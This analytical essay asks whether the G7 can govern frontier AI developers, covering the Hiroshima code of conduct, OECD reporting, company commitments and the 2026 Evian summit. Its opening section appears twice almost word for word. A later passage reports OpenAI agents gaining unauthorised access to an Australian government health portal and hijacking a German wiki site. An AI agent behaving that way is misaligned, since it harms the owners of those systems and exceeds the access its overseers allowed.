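# Can the G7 govern frontier AI developers, and can company governance make up for it if not?

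## What the G7 is, who builds frontier AI, and what governing them would require

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of rich democracies whose leaders meet once a year to coordinate policy, including on artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, comes from a handful of companies, most of them American. Can the G7 govern those companies, and if not, can the companies' own governance make up for it? The question became more urgent in June 2026, when heads of AI companies joined a working session of G7 leaders for the first time, at the summit in Evian, France. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the leaders: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." According to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026), he added that technologists have special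 knowledge about AI but no "special wisdom about humanity". The appeal also had a commercial side, since the companies' aim at Evian, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*, was to escape oversight that differs from country to country.

### The G7 as an institution

The seven states in the G7 are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, represented by the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. The group began in 1975, when six leaders met at Rambouillet after the first oil crisis. Canada joined in 1976 and the European Commission in 1977. The founders wanted an informal forum for economic and financial policy, and the group has remained informal. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) states that the G7 has "no legal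 existence, permanent secretariat or official members".

Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7* explains that the G7 makes decisions by consensus and that no treaty backs them. Any member can therefore keep a sentence out of a joint text. When the members cannot agree, the government chairing the G7 may publish a chair's statement, which represents only that government's position.

The chair, or presidency, passes to a different state each year. Its holder sets the priorities, hosts the summit, convenes the ministers, decides which outside countries to invite and pays for the work. France holds it in 2026 and the United States in 2027, followed by the United Kingdom. The EU never holds it. An AI initiative therefore depends on one government's interest for a year and then on its successor's. In 2027 the successor will be the United States, under whose law most of the leading developers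 operate.

G7 decisions are not legally binding, but many other states and international organisations look to the members because of their combined weight, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*. The French ministry credits the G7 with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. But the G7 has no staff to carry out inspections and no treaty in which its members have agreed to accept penalties. Its decisions bind a company only when a member state or the EU gives them force under its own law.

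### Where frontier AI comes from

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. Training and running these models takes enormous quantities of specialised chips, so one way to identify frontier developers is by their computing power. The figures below come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The unit is the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and the ranges are 90% confidence intervals. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

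| Developer | Parent company | Computing power used, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | Who owns the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | none | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | mostly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | presumably mostly Google |
| Anthropic | none | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | mostly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | presumably mostly Meta, with some rented |
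| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | mostly its own before SpaceX bought it |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total from the major chip designers at 17.1 million, so the five accounted for a little over a third, though these estimates have wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a government that can give orders to Microsoft or Amazon has a second way to reach the two developers. The cloud companies in the table are American, so the US government can reach OpenAI and Anthropic either directly or through their cloud suppliers.

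Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country because it works from London but is owned by Google (as reported in the news article *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*). Epoch AI (2026) counts it among the largest developers based in the United States in its notes on chip users, but lists it under both countries in its index of model capabilities. The classification matters for Epoch AI's finding, on data up to the end of 2025, that every model at the frontier since 2023 "has been developed in the United States", because Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro has one of the highest scores in the index. British law applies to the staff and offices in London, but the parent company, and presumably most of the chips, are subject first to American law. It is hard to see Britain stopping a worldwide Gemini release if Google and the US government both wanted it.

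The other G7 states have smaller developers of their own. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) lists those whose heads came to Evian: Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI reports that, of the AI models released in 2025 that Epoch's curators judged notable, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. These counts are only a rough guide, since the web edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, has 59 for the United States and 35 for China. "Notable" is also a looser category than "frontier", so a country can appear on this list without having a model that competes with the best.

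China is the only serious rival to the United States, and it is not a G7 member. How far behind it is depends on the measure. On Epoch's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four months to fourteen. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. These findings can both be right, because a small difference in score can represent months of work when models improve quickly. The gap in revenue and computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. No G7 government can control what DeepSeek or Alibaba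 does in China, which limits what any G7 rule could achieve.

Frontier AI developers depend on a supply chain that runs largely through countries without a G7 seat. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia designs, although it began operating expanded capacity in the United States in 2025. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which holds the data they process. Stanford HAI names SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States as the leading makers. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Global AI Analysis*, an anonymous web compilation that I would rely on only for the general picture, describes ASML's position as a monopoly and the Netherlands as a chokepoint. The Netherlands is represented in the G7 only through the EU. Taiwan and South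 Korea have no seat, though South Korea came to Evian as a guest.

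## What the G7 is, who builds frontier AI, and what governing them would require

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of rich democracies whose leaders meet once a year to coordinate policy, including on artificial intelligence. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, comes from a handful of companies, most of them American. Can the G7 govern those companies, and if it cannot, can the companies' own governance make up for it? The question became more urgent in June 2026, when heads of AI companies joined a working session of G7 leaders for the first time, at the summit in Evian, France. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He added that technologists have special knowledge about AI but no "special wisdom about humanity", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells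 G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* argues that the companies also came to Evian for a commercial reason, to solve the problem of oversight that differs from country to country.

### The G7 as an institution

The G7 states are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, through the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. The group began in 1975, when six countries met at Rambouillet after the first oil crisis. Canada joined in 1976 and the European Commission in 1977. The founders wanted an informal forum for economic and financial policy, and it has remained informal. The French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2025) states that the G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or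 official members".

Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7* explains that G7 decisions have no treaty basis and require consensus. Any member can therefore keep a sentence out of a joint text. When the members cannot agree, the government chairing the G7 may still publish a chair's statement, which represents only that government's position.

The G7 presidency rotates among the member states every year. The state that holds it sets the priorities, hosts the summit, convenes the ministers, decides which outside countries to invite and provides the resources. France holds it in 2026 and the United States in 2027, and the United Kingdom is next in the order. The EU never holds it. An AI initiative therefore depends on one government's interest for a year and then on the next holder's. In 2027 that holder will be the United States, under whose law most of the leading developers operate.

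G7 decisions are not legally binding, but many other states and international organisations look to them because of the members' combined weight, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*. The French ministry credits the G7 with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. But the G7 has no staff to carry out inspections and no treaty setting penalties that its members have agreed to accept. A G7 decision about a company binds that company only when a member state or the EU makes it an order under its own law.

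### Where frontier AI comes from

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. Training and running these models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so one way to identify frontier developers is by who has the computing power. The usage figures below come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The unit is the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and the ranges are 90% confidence intervals. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

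| Developer | Parent company | Computing power used, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | Who owns the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | none | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | mostly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | presumably mostly Google |
| Anthropic | none | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | mostly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | presumably mostly Meta, with some rented |
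| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | mostly its own before SpaceX bought it |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total from the major chip designers at 17.1 million, so the five developers accounted for a little over a third of it, though these estimates have wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a government that can give orders to Microsoft or Amazon has a second way to influence them. The cloud companies in the table are American, as are OpenAI and Anthropic, so the same government has both options.

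Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country because it works from London but belongs to Google, as the news article *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* points out. Epoch AI (2026) counts it among the largest developers based in the United States in its notes on chip users, but lists it under both countries in its index of model capabilities. The classification affects Epoch's finding, on data up to the end of 2025, that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, because Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro has one of the highest scores in the index. British law applies to the company's London staff and offices, but its parent company answers to American law first, and it is hard to see Britain stopping a Gemini release worldwide if Google and the US government both wanted it to go ahead.

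The other G7 states have developers of their own, on a smaller scale. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) lists those whose heads came to Evian: Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI reports that, of the 2025 models Epoch's curators judged notable, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. These counts are approximate, since the web edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. "Notable" is also a looser category than "frontier", so a country can appear on this list without having a model that competes with the best.

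China, the only serious rival to the United States in frontier AI, is not in the G7. The size of its lag depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the best American model's lead in March 2026 at only 2.7%. Both can be right, because when models improve quickly a small difference in score can represent months of work. The gap in revenue and computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of that of OpenAI and Anthropic, and estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. No G7 government can regulate DeepSeek or Alibaba within China, which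 limits what any G7 rule could achieve.

Frontier AI developers depend on a supply chain that runs largely through countries outside the G7. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's, although a TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which holds the data they process. Stanford HAI names SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States as the three leading makers. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Global AI Analysis*, an anonymous web compilation that is good for the general picture at most, says ASML has a monopoly and calls the Netherlands a chokepoint. The Netherlands is represented in the G7 only through the EU. Taiwan and South Korea are not members, though South Korea attended the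 Evian summit as a guest.

### The four powers

Governing a company requires the power to obtain information from it, set rules for it, check whether it complies, and compel it to change course or stop. These four powers are the test for every arrangement that claims to restrain a frontier developer. Different institutions can hold them. For example, a parliament may write the rule, an agency may check compliance, and a court may enforce it. But the powers depend on each other. If nobody can check compliance, the rule relies on the company's word, and an inspector who finds a breach but has no power to give orders can only publish the finding.

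A food-safety regulator in a rich democracy typically holds all four powers over a factory that makes baby food, though details differ from country to country. The regulator can demand the factory's records and the names of its suppliers. The law, or the regulator acting under it, limits what the food may contain. Inspectors can enter the factory, take samples and send them to a laboratory. If the samples turn out to be contaminated, the regulator can order a recall or close the production line. The owner may go to court but cannot simply refuse.

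A summit communiqué gives nobody the power to check an AI company or stop one. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) records that the leaders at Evian agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. They also turned to an existing G7 group of cyber experts to improve the exchange of information "as appropriate". This wording doesn't require any developer to hand over a document. It doesn't set the common standards, or specify who would carry out the evaluations and what would follow from a bad result. At best, a communiqué of this kind is an early step towards setting a rule, since officials can cite it when they ask their own ministries for staff or legislation.

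Each of the powers is harder to exercise over frontier AI than over food, beginning with information. Several of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford HAI found that the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 did not release the training code. Checking is also difficult because training happens inside data centres with little outside visibility, whereas inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, as SiliconANGLE (2026) observed after the summit. An inspector with a legal right of entry could still see far more than the public does, so the opacity is due partly to the technology and partly to who has been given access.

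Stopping a model can mean ending a training run, holding back a release, or cutting off people who already use it. An order to do one of these may not affect the others. For example, a developer can still use a model internally without releasing it.

### Who might hold them

Much of what governments and developers have agreed to so far consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no court or regulator can enforce directly. A company can usually drop such a promise openly without breaking any law, though it may face a case for deceiving customers or investors if it lies about keeping it.

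A developer's home state is the state where it is incorporated and run, and whose orders it must obey first. At Evian, Altman said that OpenAI, as "an American company", would be governed by US law, though he also recognised the sovereignty of the other democracies in the room. The home state can in principle hold all four powers, and their effects can reach far beyond its borders. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models that month, the company shut them down worldwide.

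Other states have to rely on market-access rules, which a foreign company must meet to sell in their territory. The EU's AI legislation, which sorts systems by risk and places the heaviest requirements on the most dangerous, applies to foreign developers in this way. Such rules can require documents and tests, and regulators can enforce them with fines or exclusion from the market. Their force depends on how much the company wants the customers, and a developer may decide to stay away. Barring a model from one market also does not stop anyone from training it or selling it in other countries.

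Internal governance covers the ownership rights, boards, policies, committees and reporting lines by which a company directs and restrains itself. At first sight it seems strong on the four powers, since management already has the information and can halt a training run without a judge's approval. But the people who would apply the restraint often answer to the people they would restrain, or to investors who gain from going ahead.

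Democratic oversight means control by institutions that the public authorises, can question and can remove. Parliamentary committees and agencies that answer to elected ministers both qualify. A company's board does not, however conscientious its members, because the public does not appoint them and cannot dismiss them. Oversight can also be democratic for one country's public but not for another's. An American order to an American developer has a democratic basis for Americans, but users in Canada or Japan who lose access to the model as a result did not elect the government that issued it.

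Whether the G7 can govern frontier developers therefore depends on which of the four powers its members hold and whether they will use them together. If the G7 cannot govern them, the job does not necessarily fall to the companies, because a single government may have powers that the group lacks and may be willing to use them alone. Companies' internal governance has to make up for government only where governments fall short both jointly and separately, or act too late. The remaining questions are whether a board or a safety committee can in practice stop a model that stands to earn billions and, if it can, whether the people who live with the consequences would have any say in the decision.

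## How the G7's voluntary code and company reports work

The G7's main instrument for frontier developers is a voluntary code of conduct, together with a questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply it. Both came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which G7 leaders started at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October 2023 they issued eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, along with the code, which spells out each principle as an action.

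### What a developer should do under the code

In shortened form, the eleven actions of the Hiroshima code of conduct are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including by testing before release.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
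5. Adopt and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Where technically feasible, help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on reducing societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
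10. Support international technical standards.
11. Take care over training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

A developer could learn from this list what to work on, but the code sets no capability level above which a company must hold a model back, no deadline for reporting an incident and no test with a pass mark. The first action calls for "appropriate measures", and the company judges what is appropriate. The lack of specific requirements probably helped seven governments and the EU agree on a text within six months.

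### How a company reports

In the code's first year, the G7 had no systematic way of knowing who applied it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the members asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries with a large research staff, to find ways to monitor the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* reports that the OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer on 20 organisations in 10 countries. The OECD opened the final version, the reporting framework, on 7 February 2025. Companies contributed to the design. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) describes the OECD as "informed by leading AI developers" in this work.

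The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections, by Brookings' count. The sections covered risk evaluation, information security, public documentation, internal organisation and incidents, the labelling of AI content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. The form linked each section to numbered actions in the code. Some questions needed only a yes or no, but most had a text box where companies could write anything from a single line to several pages.

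The OECD publishes each company's answers in full under the company's name. It states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication, and that the company alone is responsible for their accuracy. Companies can use a brand to show that they have taken part, but the brand does not certify that they comply with the code.

The first 19 organisations' answers appeared in April 2025, and the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* presented them as the first tangible result. By the end of the year the total was 25. The French trade publication Alliancy, in *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, called that a modest record for an initiative of the largest G7 economies. The answers were also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, reported that the OECD's own analysis had found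 that they varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure.

The OECD responded with version 2.0, launched in Paris on 28 May 2026 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Model developers, companies that build applications on the models and organisations that only use them now answer different sets of questions (OECD, 2026). Version 2.0 also adds questions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and then read how they describe it. The OECD published reports from 31 organisations on 2 October 2026 and from four more in November.

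The new form allows some comparisons that the old one did not. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, and that 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that look beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. These answers can help officials drafting guidance see which practices are uncommon. But a ticked box shows only that a company claims the practice, and the six organisations that reported none face no consequences.

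### Which developers take part

Not all frontier developers participate. The table covers the five developers with the most computing power and four other companies that matter in the G7 debate, based on the OECD's list of reports up to 19 November 2026.

| Company | Report in 2025 | Report under version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | April | October 2026 |
| Google (for Google DeepMind) | April | very probably October 2026 |
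| Anthropic | April | October 2026 |
| Meta | none | none |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | none | none |
| Microsoft | April | October 2026 |
| Amazon | October | none yet, though it pledged one |
| Cohere | none | October 2026 |
| Mistral | none | none yet, though it pledged one |

Meta and SpaceXAI are not on the list, which is a substantial gap because together they used about a quarter of the computing power of the five largest developers at the end of 2025. No Chinese, British or Italian organisation is on it either, even though Italy held the presidency when the members commissioned the questionnaire. Of the six smaller developers whose heads came to Evian, only Cohere has reported.

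Much of the growth since 2025 has come from organisations that do not build frontier models. The October 2026 group includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. France, which held the G7 presidency that year, supplied nine of the 31 reports, more than any other country. This widening was deliberate, since the OECD simplified the form largely to attract small and medium-sized firms. Simplifying the form does little for the governance of frontier AI, because Meta, which has not submitted a report, already has enough staff to complete one.

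### One answer from OpenAI

The first question on the 2025 form was how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks. OpenAI answered in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it rates models under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most serious risks. Sufficient safeguards must be in place before OpenAI deploys a model with a "High" capability score or further develops one with a "Critical" score. OpenAI added that it sorts risks by likelihood and impact into those it accepts, those it must reduce and those it will not accept.

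This is a real disclosure because it publicly commits OpenAI to a rule that covers development as well as release. But a reader can't apply the rule from the answer alone. The answer doesn't define "High" or "Critical" for any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. It also doesn't give any model's score or identify who decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI revised on the day it filed the report, gives more detail, including thresholds for each category of danger and a description of the internal review. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI left this exception out of its answer to the G7's question, so an official who read only the answer would think the rule was stricter than it was.

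OpenAI has since published another document, this time for regulators. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, serves as the company's safety framework under a Californian law on frontier AI and as a public summary for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said on its release that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law demands. OpenAI now describes its safety work in at least three documents, and only the G7 report was written for comparison with its competitors.

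By contrast, nearly every answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which uses the same form, refers the reader to a section of the company's own Transparency Hub. Anthropic answered the question about independent outside experts with two such references and named nobody. Elsewhere it lists the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the bodies that have tested its models. The information was public, but a reader comparing Anthropic with OpenAI had to gather it from another website.

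### The limits of self-description

The framework gives the G7 weak versions of two of the four powers. The G7 has set a rule, though only as a voluntary code, and it obtains whatever information companies choose to publish. It cannot check that information, because the OECD accepts companies' answers as submitted and cannot ask for internal test results or interview staff. It also cannot compel companies, since the framework has no penalty for declining to report or for reporting a practice that the company has abandoned.

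The questionnaire also works better for collecting information about policies than about events. One question in 2025 was whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, and OpenAI's entire answer was "yes". This gave readers no details that could have prepared them for the incidents of 2026. In June of that year, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, conceded that the company should have been much faster.

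In another case, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site that spring and that OpenAI officials had decided not to disclose it. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* recounts OpenAI's reply that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company then published six reports on misbehaving models and promised more, but said they were not a complete account. The fourth action of the Hiroshima code covers this kind of sharing but leaves the threshold and timing to the developer, so OpenAI could defend its silence about the wiki without rejecting the code.

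### Whether governments and companies keep their promises

The best-known scores for G7 promises measure compliance by governments. The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, selects commitments from each summit and tracks what members do about them until the next one. A member receives +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to act or acting against the promise. The group averages these scores and converts them to percentages, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. A member that only partly kept every promise would therefore score 50%, so a summit's compliance rate can look high even if many promises were only partly kept. A score can also be high because the promise was easy to keep. Leaders who promise to support a code of conduct can comply by funding meetings about it, whatever OpenAI or Meta does.

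The most careful test of whether companies keep their voluntary commitments covers those made to the White House, not the G7. Seven AI companies made eight such commitments in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) splits the commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. The researchers looked for public documents from each company and gave it a 1 on an indicator if these showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

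OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average for the 16 companies was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero could have broken its promise, or it could have kept the promise without publishing anything, since it may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. The study is therefore a sound measure of how much the public can confirm, but a much weaker measure of how companies behave.

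The commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen developers, later joined by four others, promised to publish a safety framework stating when they would consider a risk intolerable before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025. That is a majority of the signatories, but the count doesn't show whether companies follow their frameworks. OpenAI (2025) said in its own progress report, issued just before the Paris summit, that it "remains committed" to the promises, as one would expect of a company reporting on itself.

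The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, assesses companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral in last place. None of the three has filed a Hiroshima report, but this is probably more because companies with established safety teams find it easy to report than because reporting makes companies safer. Meta has never reported either, yet it rose from sixth place to fourth.

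The index also records that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their older promises to ban military uses of their models. They did not need approval from any outside body to do so.

Promises to fill in the Hiroshima questionnaire are the easiest to check. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen companies that pledged to report when the framework opened. Twelve had reported by the end of April 2025, and Amazon followed six months later. The record for version 2.0 is weaker so far. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it by May 2026, but a comparison of the OECD's two lists shows that only about 20 of them had published a report by 19 November. The rest still have time, since the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gives 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for its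 next analysis. These records suggest that large developers usually keep promises that are easy to keep and whose results everyone can see. They are much weaker evidence that developers will keep demanding promises that only insiders can observe.

### Is the code worth having?

The first argument for the code is that it provides a shared vocabulary, so regulators in Tokyo and Ottawa can put the same questions to a developer and know roughly what "risk evaluation" or "incident" covers. Salesforce argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that a common report reduces the fragmentation of AI rules, and at the 2026 launch Microsoft's representative called structured information sharing indispensable. Both companies sell AI products across borders and would gain from filling in fewer forms, so their enthusiasm shows that the framework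 suits business but doesn't show that it restrains anyone.

Critics reply that a shared vocabulary is of little use if every company is describing itself. Supporters can point out that the answers are public and signed, so a journalist, a rival or an employee can compare them with the company's other statements, as with OpenAI's missing exception. Version 2.0 makes such comparisons easier. But this scrutiny works only where there is a second document or a witness. No outsider could have discovered the German wiki incident from the published answers.

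Supporters also hope that the code will make later legislation easier. This is plausible, because a company that has already organised its records around the code's eleven actions will find it easier to comply with a statute on the same subjects. So far, however, much of the influence seems to have run from law to voluntary practice. Hersey found that companies stressed EU legislation in their first reports as a source of their approach to governance, and OpenAI wrote its newest safety document to satisfy California and EU requirements. The OECD warns that taking part does not count as complying with any other framework. Governments without an AI law could still use the code as a draft, but legislatures would have to add thresholds, deadlines and inspectors.

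American participation is the hardest of the three benefits to replace. The US government joined the consensus on the code in 2023, and three of the five largest developers, all under American control, have answered the questionnaire. A mandatory scheme run by the other six members might have obtained more detail, but it would have left out the United States, the developers' home country. With the voluntary code, the G7 secured American cooperation by asking for very little, but Meta and SpaceXAI still did not take part.

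## Why G7 action on frontier AI depends on American consent

The Hiroshima code was easy for the US government to accept because it left every decision to the companies. By the autumn of 2026 France, which held the G7 presidency, was asking the other members to go further and set up a group of senior officials to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. France needed every member to agree, and the US, whose companies build most of the models, would not.

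### The May declaration

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May to issue a joint declaration. Two days earlier, French officials told journalists that the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players" and would not commit to tackling the tech sector's environmental impact (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech*). This is one side's account of a negotiation that was still going on, but the final declaration is consistent with it.

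In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), ministers recognised that AI models can have design flaws and security vulnerabilities, and that malicious actors may use them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They promised a "pro-innovation approach" to these dangers and commended the revised Hiroshima questionnaire, but did not require developers to do anything. Their main new step on risk was to open discussions on making risk assessment methods easier to compare. These would include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government AI institutes work on testing methods.

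Diplomats signal the strength of an agreement through their verbs. The ministers "commend" the Hiroshima questionnaire and "support" a set of principles for protecting children online, but they only "note" the French presidency's work on the energy and resources that AI consumes, which means they acknowledge that it exists. France could apparently keep this part of its environmental programme in the text only in that weak form. The declaration contains even less about regulating the companies, because a government has little reason to draft a proposal it knows another will refuse. The declaration therefore doesn't show everything the seven governments wanted.

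### The summit at Evian

Before the leaders met from 15 to 17 June, a Canadian official predicted that they would issue separate statements on each subject instead of one comprehensive communiqué. Peter Boehm, who represented two Canadian prime ministers in preparing six G7 summits, thought Donald Trump was a very big factor in this. In Global News' *Canada and France to deepen intelligence exchanges, Carney says in Paris*, he questioned the point of seeking consensus when it means "watering down" a text until it is no longer credible.

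The leaders dealt with frontier AI in one paragraph of the G7 statement on the global economy. They asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, financial institutions and tech companies, including effects on productivity and jobs. They also turned to the G7's cyber expert group and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The paragraph leaves all this work to officials and sets no deadline. Bitter recorded that the leaders also agreed to impartial evaluations, and France's later proposal would have created a group to carry them out.

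The AI lunch took place on the last day of the summit. According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), G7 leaders had met company representatives in a formal summit session only once before, when Nicolas Sarkozy hosted internet executives at Deauville in 2011. The National (2026) reported that twelve technology leaders were invited, including Alexandr Wang of Meta and Vivek Raghavan of the Indian company Sarvam AI. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reported that eleven attended and that the talks lasted more than two hours.

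Altman wanted an international forum where countries would agree on standards for evaluating and testing models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind instead called for a coalition led by the United States, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relies on people who spoke anonymously to CNBC. Amodei wanted the cooperation to include structured access to frontier models, and trade in chips and components that would exclude China. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

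Two European executives spoke to Politico after the lunch. Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia thought common standards were the most realistic thing to agree on. Arthur Mensch of Mistral said he had spoken there about keeping supply chains interdependent. He also warned that American companies could become unassailable in other countries if they owned and enforced the standards. Mensch competes with those companies, so he would lose from standards written around their practices. But he has a point, since OpenAI would have little extra work to do if the standards required a test it already runs, while a smaller developer might have to build the test from scratch.

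None of these requests would have given a group of governments the power to stop a model. The coalition that Amodei and Hassabis wanted would also have depended on American consent from the start.

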